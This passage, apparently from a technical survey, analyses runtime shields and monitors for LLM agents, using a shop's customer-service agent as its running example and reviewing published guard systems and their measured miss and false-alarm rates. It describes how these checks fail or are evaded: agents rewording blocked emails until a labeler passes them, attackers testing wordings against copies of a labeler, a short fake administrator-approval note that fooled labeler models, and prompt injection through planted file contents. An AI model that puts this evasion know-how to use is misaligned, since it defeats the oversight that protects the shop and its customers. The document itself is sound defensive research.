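The shop can limit $k$ by handing the task to a human after the third blocked call. The agent then has at most three chances, and the bound for $\beta=0.01$ is about 3%. But harmless emails blocked by mistake also count toward the three. If the labeler wrongly blocks each harmless email with an independent probability of 1%, a task with 100 harmless emails would end early about 8% of the time.

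### Why a test set doesn't supply β

The obvious way to estimate $\beta$ is to collect hazardous emails, run the labeler on them and count the misses. The Clopper–Pearson interval then gives an upper bound on $\beta$. If the labeler misses none of $N$ examples, the bound at 95% confidence is $1-0.05^{1/N}$, so showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 hazardous examples without a miss. To keep the total risk at 1% over a hundred hazardous proposals, $\beta$ must be about 0.0001, and showing this takes about 30,000 examples without a miss.

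Even then, the measured miss rate is an average over the test emails. Suppose the labeler catches every leak stated in plain words and misses every hinted one, and one test email in a hundred is a hint. The measured miss rate is 1%, but for an agent that leaks only through hints it is 100%. The guarantee needs a $\beta$ that covers the worst call the agent might make.

A shield also changes which calls the agent makes. When the shield blocks an email, the agent will often reword it and try again. Most labelers give the same text much the same label each time, so resending the same email achieves little, but a new wording might pass. If the agent keeps rewriting until an email passes, that email is either harmless or a leak that the labeler can't recognise, even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone. Each rewrite that still leaks also adds one to $k$. Outsiders can deliberately look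 for wordings that get past the labeler, since customers write much of the text it reads and someone with a similar labeler can test wordings on their own copy.

Labelers can do badly on unfamiliar text even when nobody is trying to fool them. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that checks prompts before a language model receives them. The paper reports that a simpler classifier, based on which words a text contains, fell to 53.29% accuracy on a Chinese safety test that differed from its training data.

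### One wrong label can last

The shop asks customers who can't log in to answer questions about their past orders, and a labeler judges the answers. An impostor guesses well enough that the labeler marks them as authenticated. The rule's automaton moves to its "after authentication" state and stays there. The shield then permits every refund call the impostor requests, although each one is hazardous.

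After that first mistake, the probability of a miss is 1, so no $\beta$ below 1 holds for the later refunds. The designer therefore has to count the hazard at the message that gets the impostor authenticated. Then $k$ includes every message in which the impostor might fool the labeler, so an impostor who can send thirty messages has thirty chances. Limiting customers to three answers would strengthen the guarantee more than a slightly better labeler would.

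Some guards reuse old labels to save time. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for groups of agents that checks both their tool calls and the messages they send each other. A language model updates the predicates, and ordinary logic tests the rules against them. At each step, the guard updates only the few predicates that a search finds seem most relevant to the latest event, plus those that the rules for the proposed tool need. It assumes that the others haven't changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a violation spread over several steps could depend on a predicate that the search didn't pick.

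This shortcut did no visible harm in tests. When the guard re-evaluated every predicate at every step, it caught the same 85.2% of harmful tasks but blocked 7.4% of harmless ones, compared with 2.3% with the shortcut, because more labels meant more chances for error.

### Most blocks may be false alarms

Hazards are usually rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is hazardous, and the labeler detects 99% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. Out of 100,000 calls, the shield blocks 99 of the 100 hazardous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 1,098 blocks are correct.

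Halving the miss rate hardly changes the share of blocks that are correct, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about 50%. A human who reviews the blocks will soon learn that nearly all of them are mistakes and may start to approve the actions without reading them. An agent that works alone will either abandon legitimate tasks or keep looking for a way around the blocks, which produces the rewording described above. Wrong labels can make a shield worse than none, as when agents using MENTOR's weaker labelers scored lower than agents with no shield.

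A false alarm rate of 1% is also hard to achieve on difficult text. One model tested in *COGNIT-Guard* wrongly flagged 85 of 238 (35.71%) legitimate legal and compliance questions that contained alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article. The words seem to have triggered the flags, regardless of the questions' meaning. The shop's labeler could easily make the same mistake when a customer asks how the shop protects her address.

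### How much guards miss

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is a guard for agents that work on websites. GPT-4o turns policy documents into LTL rules and groups them by the action they concern. When the agent proposes an action, the guard uses language models, moderation services and searches of the history to mark each relevant predicate true or false. It then runs code to check each rule.

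The last step uses probabilities. Each rule $r$ has a weight $\theta_r$, which Chen and colleagues learn from labeled examples. The guard compares two possible worlds that differ only in whether the agent takes the action. The probability of each is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied}} \theta_r\Big),$$

and the guard permits the action if the probability of the world with the action, minus that of the world without it, is at least a threshold $\epsilon$.

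Suppose the only rule is that refunds need authentication, the customer hasn't authenticated, and $\epsilon=-0.1$. Withholding the refund satisfies the rule and paying it doesn't. If the rule's weight is 2, the probabilities are 0.88 for withholding and 0.12 for paying. The difference is −0.76, so the guard blocks the refund. If the weight is 0.2, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and the difference is just above −0.1, so the guard permits the refund even though every label is correct.

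Chen and colleagues chose soft weights because some of the extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too much. The weights represent uncertainty about the rules but not about the labels, which are simply true or false, so a wrong label counts as much as a right one.

On its developers' own benchmark of about 3,000 recorded runs, most of them produced by attacks on a web agent, the guard judged 90.4% of runs correctly when the attack went through the agent's memory and 91.7% when it went through the web page. It wrongly flagged 5.6% and 4.0% of safe runs, respectively. On average, it identified 90.1% of the rules that a run broke. GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt identified 31.5%, so splitting the policy into rules helped.

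In a separate test, the guard ran alongside the agent and gave it feedback after each step. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, though about half still broke a rule. On the shopping site, that share rose from 46.8% to 65.3%.

Yang and colleagues tested their guard on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. With OpenAI's GPT-4o models, it caught 85.2% of the harmful tasks and blocked 2.3% of the harmless ones, consistent with 75 and 2 tasks out of 88 each. With the open model Qwen3-235B in every role, it caught 88.6% and blocked 15.9%. A version in which a single model decided without a second opinion caught every harmful task but also blocked 34.1% of the harmless ones.

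These figures make the guard look better than $\beta$ would. Yang and colleagues count a task as caught if the agent itself refuses it, so the figures partly reflect the agent's own refusals. They also describe whole tasks, whereas $\beta$ applies to single calls after any history. If $\beta$ were 14.8%, the share of harmful tasks that got through, five hazardous proposals would raise the bound to 55%.

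Newer models would probably miss less than GPT-4o, but that doesn't tell us how much any of these guards would miss against an attacker who studies the guard and adapts to it. Chen and colleagues' attacks targeted the agent, and the guard's task was to notice the results. Yang and colleagues keep untrusted text apart from the guard's instructions and remove phrases that look like commands, but they say a skilled attacker might still get a false label out of the model that tracks the state, and they leave this as an open challenge. Their guard also raises an agent's threat score after suspicious events and then examines the agent more strictly, which is a sensible response to repeated attempts. Without this feature, the guard caught fewer harmful tasks and blocked more harmless ones.

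### Conformal calibration

A labeler usually produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which the shield treats a call as hazardous. Conformal prediction, which can limit translation errors, can also set this threshold. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies it to emails, with phishing and spam as the hazard.

They take $n$ emails known to be legitimate and compute the score $s_i$ of each. For a new email $x$ with score $s(x)$, they calculate

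$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and flag the email if $p(x) \le \alpha$. With $n = 2{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this means flagging an email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate ones scored as high. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the new legitimate email could equally well have been any of those in the sample. Its rank among them is then random, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. The proof doesn't depend on how good the scores are.

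This guarantee covers false alarms, and the labeler may miss more hazards to meet it. The table compares an ordinary threshold, which Bista and colleagues tuned on separate data, with the conformal threshold at $\alpha = 0.01$. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 26,202 emails from the same collections, and gave the two larger models only a prompt.

| Labeler | Ordinary: missed | Ordinary: false alarms | Conformal: missed | Conformal: false alarms |
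|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.2% | 4.0% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 1.5% | 43.6% | 0.1% |

The two large models did badly because their scores were coarse. Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, so many legitimate and hazardous emails got the same score and no threshold could separate them. Averaging three GPT-4o runs with some randomness in the scoring gave 105 different values and reduced the miss rate from 71.5% for a single run to 26.8%, at about the same rate of false alarms. Bista and colleagues say they would reject the original GPT-4o scorer at this setting.

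BERT's results look good enough for a shield partly, perhaps, because it learned to recognise which collection an email came from, which wouldn't help with next month's emails. A simple classifier could identify the collection 97.7% of the time. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, false alarms rose to 2.1%, twice the limit. If the new legitimate emails differ from the calibration sample by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, the limit becomes $\alpha + \varepsilon$. If 2% of incoming mail is hazardous, about two in nine emails flagged by the conformal version of BERT are legitimate.

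A shield needs a limit on how often it misses hazards, and conformal calibration can provide one if the sample consists of known hazards. The designer sets the threshold so that the probability of missing a new hazard from the same source is at most $\beta$. For $\beta=0.01$, this needs at least 99 sample hazards. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) applies this method to references that don't support the claims they accompany. On held-out data from the same source, the catch rates matched the targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. With only 25 calibration examples and a target of 90%, a threshold taken directly from the sample caught 85%, while the conformal threshold caught 92%.

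When the calibration examples came from somewhere other than actual use, the guarantee depended on how hard those examples were. A threshold set on easy hazards is too lenient for subtle ones. Recalibrating on examples from actual use restored the catch rate, but people then had to review more of the output.

The shop could collect leaks from its own agent and recalibrate every month, which seems worth doing. But once the shield blocks an email and the agent rewrites it, the new email is no longer a random draw from that sample, so the calibrated rate isn't the $\beta$ that the formula needs.

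### Adding up several uncertain labels

Using a threshold to turn each score into yes or no before the rule combines them can hide a risk spread across several labels. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is about to send text to an outside service. A rule forbids this if the text depends on any message about a certain client. The text draws on two earlier messages, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being about the client. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, neither is labeled as being about the client, so a monitor like FORGE permits the call.

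The rule concerns whether either message mentions the client. If the two events are independent, the probability is $1 - 0.55 \times 0.75$, or about 0.59. If they never happen together, it is 0.70, and if the second happens only when the first does, it is 0.45. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume nothing about how the events depend on each other unless the designer has that information, so their monitor uses the highest value, 0.70. With a limit of 0.5, it blocks the call.

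The main worked example has four commands. The agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data from A gets through only if A is sensitive and the tool fails, so the probability is at most 0.1. Adding the probability for B gives a bound of $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$ for the merged file. Assuming independence gives $0.09 + 0.2 - 0.018 = 0.272$, and a monitor that used this figure and blocked at 30% would allow the file to be sent.

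The independence assumption can be much less accurate than this. If an agent runs the removal tool twice on the same file, the true failure rate stays near 0.1, rather than the 0.01 obtained by multiplying the two rates, because a tool that missed an address once will probably miss it again.

Finding the exact worst case means searching over every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that this method never underestimates the worst-case risk, though it can block more than necessary.

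The tests used recorded runs of agents, 197 from one collection of command-line tasks and 377 from another. With a risk limit of 0.2 on the first collection, the method flagged every run whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit and no others. Sampling under independence flagged 60.0% of the runs it should have, and the best version with a yes-or-no threshold for each label flagged 71.6%. The method took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average, which is fast enough to use between calls.

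However, the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and used the exact calculation's results as the correct answers. The experiment shows that the arithmetic is sound and fast, but it involved no real labeler or real leaks, so it gives no evidence about how many leaks the method would stop in practice.

In practice, someone has to supply the probabilities. A classifier's score of 0.45 is a probability only if 45% of messages with that score are about the client. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest measuring failure rates on representative data with known answers, using the Clopper–Pearson interval. They also assume that attackers can't influence when the tools fail, because the tools either receive only trusted inputs or resist manipulation, and they leave it to others to check this. In the shop, customers write the messages, so the assumption fails for the labels that matter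 most.

The bound also grows with the length of the task, because in the worst case many small risks add up. If each of a hundred emails has a 1% chance of containing something private, the bound reaches 100%, and the monitor blocks the next email regardless of its content. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method and attribute it to making no assumptions about how the risks depend on one another.

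### Noisy and missing observations

Engineers had to deal with unreliable observations long before language models. In runtime verification, the field that builds monitors for running systems, a monitor may receive messages from a spacecraft out of order or lose readings from a drone. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines a logic for deciding which rules a monitor can still check when an event in the record is lost, repeated, swapped with a neighbouring event, or changed into another.

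Changes to the record affect the shop's rules differently. Repeating an event doesn't change whether "no refund before authentication" holds, because that rule depends only on order. It can change whether the rule that an email must follow within three calls holds, because that rule counts steps. Swapping an authentication with the refund after it breaks the refund rule.

A wrong label replaces one event in the record with another. If any number of labels can be wrong, a shield cannot guarantee any safety rule that can be broken, because enough wrong labels can make the record of a violation look harmless, or the record of harmless behavior look like a violation. Any useful guarantee therefore needs a limit on the errors, such as $\beta$.

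Sometimes the labeler can at least mark a label as unknown. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) represents an imprecise or missing value as an unknown in a formula and uses a solver to find which verdicts remain possible. The designer can narrow these down by adding assumptions about the system. The paper tries the method on software for testing car emissions and on heart-rate monitoring.

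If the labeler is uncertain about whether the customer has authenticated, a shield could keep both game states and permit only calls that are safe in both. It would then allow an order lookup but block a refund until the customer logs in. This works only when the labeler reports its uncertainty. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong label, the shield would keep only the wrong state.

Probabilities let the shield revise its assessment later. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) studies systems whose true state is hidden but produces observations with known probabilities. Its monitor raises an alarm when the probability of an unsafe state, given the observations so far, exceeds a chosen threshold.

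Suppose one customer in a hundred is an impostor, and the labeler marks 99% of messages from real customers and 10% of messages from impostors as fitting the account. After one message marked as fitting, the chance that the customer is an impostor is 0.1%. If the next message is marked as not fitting, the chance rises to about 8%, and a monitor with a 5% threshold raises an alarm despite the first label.

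Van der Maas and Junges construct monitors that are finite automata, like the rule automaton in a shield, and their method guarantees that an automaton classifies every sequence of observations correctly. They prove that checking this is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The shop's larger difficulty is the list of probabilities. The calculation above also assumes that the labeler's errors on successive messages are independent once we know who is writing, but an impostor who has Ana's old emails will probably fool the labeler every time.

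Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that language models could help monitors by predicting what will happen next, and that a monitor should discard unreliable predictions and return to ordinary monitoring. This is safe because the monitor can work without predictions, but it is harder to do the same with labels. If the shop stops trusting its labeler on whether an email reveals someone's details, the rule has no other source for that fact, and the only safe default is to treat every email as a leak.

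## What a monitor can enforce without a model of consequences

Most safeguards built for language-model agents are monitors like FORGE, which check each proposed call against a rule and a log of earlier calls and results. They don't need a list of what might happen after each call.

Without an environment model, a monitor can guarantee only that the sequence of calls that actually ran obeys the rule. A shield also guarantees that the agent can keep obeying the rule whatever happens next. This extra guarantee matters a lot for some of the shop's rules and not at all for others.

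### Rules that blocking can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and can intervene only by stopping it. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties.

Suppose the shop's rule is that the agent must send an email after every refund, with no deadline. The agent refunds Ana and then looks up orders forever. No lookup breaks the rule, because the agent could still send the email next. If the monitor blocked one of the lookups, it would also interfere with an agent that was about to send the email, since both agents have the same log so far. A monitor that never interferes with obedient agents therefore has to permit every lookup, even though Ana never gets her email.

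In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold a call and release it later. The shop's monitor could hold Ana's refund until the agent proposes the email, then run both. But an agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a monitor can't enforce "every payment is later confirmed" if it must decide on each irreversible call before that call runs.

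Ray's first theorem gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for such a monitor to enforce a rule, meaning that it stops every violation and never interferes with an agent whose calls all comply. The rule must be a safety property that at least one sequence satisfies, and the monitor's machinery must be able to recognise every log that hasn't yet broken the rule. In Ray's model, that machinery is an automaton with a fixed number of slots for data, such as a customer's name, and a counter for each key, such as the amount refunded to each customer today. Letting the monitor replace calls as well as block them doesn't let it enforce any more rules. The theorem assumes the monitor knows the true value of every predicate, so it doesn't cover the problems with labelers.

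A shop would like software to warn it when a set of rules can never block anything, since that is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can always tell whether a set of rules has this flaw when the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test them for zero. If counters only go up, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, a program can always tell. Spending caps, authentication before access and "send nothing after the customer withdraws consent" can all be written this way.

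### When a monitor is as good as a shield

A monitor permits any call that leaves the rule unbroken, while a shield permits only calls that lead to the winning region. They permit the same calls if every state where the rule is unbroken is in the winning region. This holds when the rule mentions only the agent's own calls and some permitted call always remains. The agent can then keep making permitted calls forever, whatever a customer or server does.

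"Every refund follows authentication" passes this test. Authentication depends on what the login tool returns, but only a refund can break the rule, and the agent can always look up an order instead. A monitor with correct labels therefore enforces the rule exactly and blocks the same calls a shield would.

The confirmation rule fails the test because meeting its deadline of three calls depends on the mail server, which may reject a message once. Suppose the agent refunds Ana and then looks up two orders. The monitor permits both lookups because the email can still go out on the third call. The agent sends it, the server rejects it, and the rule is broken. A shield whose model included this possible rejection would have blocked the second lookup.

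An agent can also get stuck under rules that mention only its own calls. Suppose the manual requires the agent to close the ticket on the next call after a refund, and forbids closing a ticket before saving the customer's photos. If the agent refunds before saving the photos, saving them next would break the first rule and closing the ticket would break the second. A monitor that checks each call only against the log so far permits the refund and then blocks every later call. The ticket stays open after the refund, but the guarantee holds because the calls that ran broke no rule. Under Ray's definitions, a blocked call leaves no trace in the log, and a run in which the monitor blocks forever counts as safe.

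A monitor can avoid the stuck ticket without knowing anything about the environment, by searching the rules for some way to continue. It can permit a call only if the call breaks no rule now and leaves at least one continuation that keeps the rules. A shield is stricter and permits a call only if the agent can then keep the rules whatever the environment does. The lookups before Ana's email pass the monitor's test because the server might accept the message, but the second lookup fails the shield's.

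### AgentSpec checks the present call

In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) describe a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user before continuing. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or tell the language model to reconsider. This last option is much weaker than the others because it returns the decision to the model that proposed the call.

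AgentSpec's hand-written rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents, on prompts that covered 25 types of vulnerability. They also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of household-robot tasks and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios tested, and added only milliseconds of delay. These rates were measured on particular tests. Wang and his co-authors aim to keep a run safe according to the rules at every point, but whether it stays safe depends on which events and predicates somebody has written down.

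### Agent-C searches for a legal continuation

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, applies the stricter test. Its rules require that one call come before or after another, or that every call to a tool satisfy some condition. The software translates the rules and the log into logical formulas. When the agent proposes a call, the Z3 solver checks whether the log, with that call added, can continue in some way that satisfies the rules. If it can't, the software discards the call and the language model writes another. Kamath and colleagues explain that requiring every continuation to be safe would be too strict, because one can nearly always imagine a continuation that breaks a rule.

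Rules can also query the tools' databases. For example, a rule can let an agent read an order only if an earlier login returned the identity of that order's owner, or require a refund to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Checking the owner's identity prevents the aliasing that arises when a single predicate records only that somebody has logged in. These rules assume that no other process changes the databases, so they would fail if a colleague refunded the same order a second before the agent did.

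Kamath and colleagues prove that after every call Agent-C allows, the log still has a legal continuation, and that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. A run can also end in an error state with duties still pending, which the theorem doesn't cover. For the shop, a rule can require the agent to make an email call after each refund. It can't require the server to accept the message, because rules can't refer to the results of future calls, and it can't set a deadline of three calls, because the rule language can't refer to the next step.

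The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They also included 17 scenarios in each domain where the customer wants something forbidden. The table shows average results over three trials for agents with and without Agent-C.

| Agent and domain | Obeyed the rules | Obeyed them and finished the task | Obeyed the rules, hostile customer |
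|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93 → 100% | 77 → 80% | 24 → 100% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92 → 100% | 71 → 74% | 71 → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70 → 100% | 42 → 44% | 47 → 100% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71 → 100% | 38 → 43% | 78 → 100% |

The 100% figures are expected given the theorem, so the more interesting result is that task success didn't fall. The gains in task success are small. The success rates in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* are lower, rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Small models benefited much more. Qwen3-32B went from 26% to 53% on the retail tasks, compared with 37% under AgentSpec. On the airline tasks it did slightly better under AgentSpec (39% versus 36%), but it broke the rules in about a fifth of those runs.

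### Contracts separate the agent's duties from everyone else's

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, split each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. The assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that every refund stays within the authorised limit. Their system, ContrAgent, likewise separates predicates that depend on the agent (what it calls and how often) from those that depend on the environment (tool results, user messages and permissions).

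ContrAgent distinguishes a rule that has not yet been met from one that can no longer be met. If the agent issues a refund without sending a confirmation email, the duty to confirm is unmet, but ContrAgent lets the agent continue. It blocks a call only when the violation is permanent. When the agent tries to finish, ContrAgent sends a reminder of every unmet duty. If the agent ignores the reminder, the contract fails, but the refund has already gone through. ContrAgent can also be late to detect that a rule can no longer be met, because it simplifies the remaining formula after each event and blocks only when that formula reduces to "false".

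If an assumption fails permanently, the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee, much as the tank's shield stops restricting actions in the paradise state. Unlike that shield, ContrAgent reports the failure and can withhold the offending result from the agent, though this doesn't undo what the tool did to produce it.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on operating procedures from seven domains, such as a bank and a library, with 40 tasks in each. Some tasks were allowed and others were forbidden. Without supervision, the agent completed 91% of the allowed tasks but stopped only 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% and stopped 98%. With the procedure in its prompt, it completed 64% and stopped 94%. Using a second language model to judge every call also stopped 98% of the forbidden tasks, but it blocked so much legitimate work that only 24%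 of the allowed tasks were completed. ContrAgent added about 0.14 seconds per task, compared with 1.34 for the second model.

### LEANGUARD proves the checker correct

A monitor is a program, and it may have bugs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write both the policy and the monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. The monitor allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement that applies, and it matches no prohibition. If a fact is missing or malformed, the monitor blocks the call, whereas Datalog lets whoever writes the rules decide whether missing information should block or allow an action.

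Sankar and colleagues prove that every call the monitor allows satisfies the policy's meaning in temporal logic. The agent therefore can't cause anything the policy forbids, provided that the monitor's facts match the real databases and every call that matters goes through the monitor. Like FORGE's guarantee, the proof doesn't cover mistakes in writing the policy.

The monitor takes its facts from the databases and the log, never from the text of a tool's output, so a planted note that the customer has already agreed has no effect. Each confirmation covers one exact call and works once, so confirming a refund for a mug doesn't confirm one for a laptop. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a chat into a confirmation. In the experiments, a separate language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes.

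All of LEANGUARD's temporal operators refer to the past, so a rule can require a login before a refund but can't require an email afterward.

On τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 calls that broke the policy, in 28 of 1,390 runs, when nothing stopped them. LEANGUARD refused 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call hadn't run. When the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success fell to 70.9%, a drop that could be chance. Agents later met the missing requirement and repeated the call for 9.1% of refused actions with the fuller message, compared with 5.5% without it.

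Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. In replays of old refusals, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls whose only fault was a wrong argument, usually in about 2 milliseconds. Of these corrections, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so nobody yet knows how much they would help.

A test on DTap, a collection of attacks, shows how much results can depend on permissions. Attacks through the user's own instructions succeeded in 57.9% of runs without LEANGUARD and 5.9% with it. But the agents had permission only to read, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The fairest comparison is the telecom domain, where harmless tasks rarely require changes. There, attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and harmless tasks were unaffected.

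### Facts outside the log

A monitor can't enforce "no customer is defrauded" by checking only the log of messages and calls, because whether a customer is defrauded can depend on facts the log doesn't record. Suppose Ana's nephew knows her password, logs in and asks for a refund as a voucher. On another day, Ana logs in and types the same words. The two logs are identical, so any monitor will treat the requests the same way, and it will either refuse Ana or give her nephew the refund.

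In Ray's terms, a rule is a set of permitted sequences of calls, and fraud doesn't correspond to any such set. If the monitor had a reliable outside source for whether the person typing is the account holder, it could enforce "pay only the account holder" exactly, as an ordinary safety rule. But the shop has only a login and a chat, which don't reliably show who is typing.

Guarantees about calls can still be very strong. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes the AI might output any action and requires the software around it to enforce the policy whatever it outputs. As with a shield, the guarantee holds whatever the AI intends, but the policy can only cover what crosses the boundary between the AI and its tools, such as the recipient of an email.

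An agent's chat messages can do harm without any tool call. With LEANGUARD, attacks that aimed only at the text of the agent's answer still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without it. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 language models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and in 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent had made no malicious call.

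As in the retail runs without FORGE, an agent can score well while breaking rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded τ²-bench runs, which the benchmark scores only by the final state of the database. Between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, though few customers would mind that. Not counting violations of this rule, Claude succeeded on all four attempts without a violation in 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains.

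### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray's remaining theorems concern rules that depend on a learned labeler. For a single decision that doesn't affect anything later, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate. No ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can get below that rate, though extra information sometimes makes a lower one possible.

Calibrating the labeler on known hazards to a miss rate of at most $\delta/H$ limits the chance of a violation in a task of $H$ calls to $\delta$. If an attacker can change the text that the labeler reads, and can thereby raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$, the limit becomes

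$$\delta + H\eta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, ten calls and $\eta = 0.02$, the formula's result rises from 5% to 25%. In one of Ray's experiments, a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 language models acting as labelers. The formula gives no protection against an increase that large.

Calibration can also fail without an attacker. Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a target miss rate of 5%, the calibrated threshold for every model blocked everything. This was due more to the small sample than to the quality of the models, because calibrating on half of the attackers' goals leaves at most 18 examples, and a 5% target needs at least 19. With a 10% target, one of the better models missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

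These limits don't cover how the agent reacts to being blocked. Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically without a monitor and get identical scores for their calls. When the monitor blocks the first call, one agent finishes safely while the other proposes a new violation, so the monitor has to intervene more often to keep the second agent safe. The shop can't tell from logs collected without the monitor which kind of agent it has. Replaying recorded attacks has the same weakness, since a replay ends at the first block.

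Ray ran a small agent on 949 tasks with planted attacks, with and without a monitor, to measure how the agent reacts to being blocked. A strict monitor cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it intervened in 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient monitor intervened in 12% of calls, and 3.2% of attacks still succeeded, a drop from 4.7% that could be chance. In a paired test of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient monitor and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those 22 as proof that blocking changes what the agent does later, although some may be ordinary variation between runs.

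Ray shows that if the designer has a finite model of how the agent and its surroundings respond to each block, a standard optimisation finds the least costly monitor for any given level of risk. At the start of each task, this monitor picks at random between at most two fixed strategies, then follows the one it picked. Finding it still requires a model of consequences, including how the agent reacts to being blocked.

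## Redesigning tools and environments so that they can be shielded

An engineer who doubts that the tank's valve lets in at most 2 litres per second can measure the flow more carefully, or can make the model true by fitting a pipe too narrow to carry more. The shop can likewise replace any of its agent's tools whose effects nobody can list with tools whose effects are few and known. Each replacement also takes away something the agent could do before.

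### Typed tools in place of a shell

A typed tool is an operation with a fixed list of arguments, each limited to a declared kind of value, such as an order number or a sum of money. Suppose the shop's agent uses the shell mainly to restart the web server and check how full the disk is. Two typed tools without arguments can do both jobs. The shield then has a finite set of actions without having to group commands, and an engineer can write down what a restart may lead to, which nobody could do for "run a command".

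*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an assistant that sorts a user's files. If the assistant has a shell, an instruction planted in any file could make it run harmful code. Limiting it to commands that search for and move files isn't enough, because a planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A better design gives each file to a separate language model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no, or pick a category from a fixed list. At worst, a malicious file then ends up in the wrong place. But this design only works for jobs that can be split into small questions like these, which rules out requests such as "find out why my laptop is slow".

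Typed tools prevent some violations even without checks. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, ran GPT-5 on 300 tasks with electronic medical records. With two general-purpose tools for sending web requests, the agent broke at least one checkable rule in 39% of runs. With eight typed tools, it did so in 23%. Adding checks to the same eight tools brought this to zero, because the checks reject every call that breaks those rules. The agent completed 64% of tasks with the general tools, 59% with the typed ones and 67% with the checked ones. The difference between 64% and 67% could be due to chance.

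### Recipients and permissions

The email tool can take a customer number instead of an address, with software fetching the address from the database. The shield can then check exactly who will receive the email, and neither a persuasive customer nor a planted instruction can add a recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an email to a safe recipient can still do harm, because an attacker might want the agent to email a colleague and ask them to ignore an alert. For routine messages, such as order confirmations, the shop can also use a template into which software copies the order number and the amount, so no labeler has to read the email.

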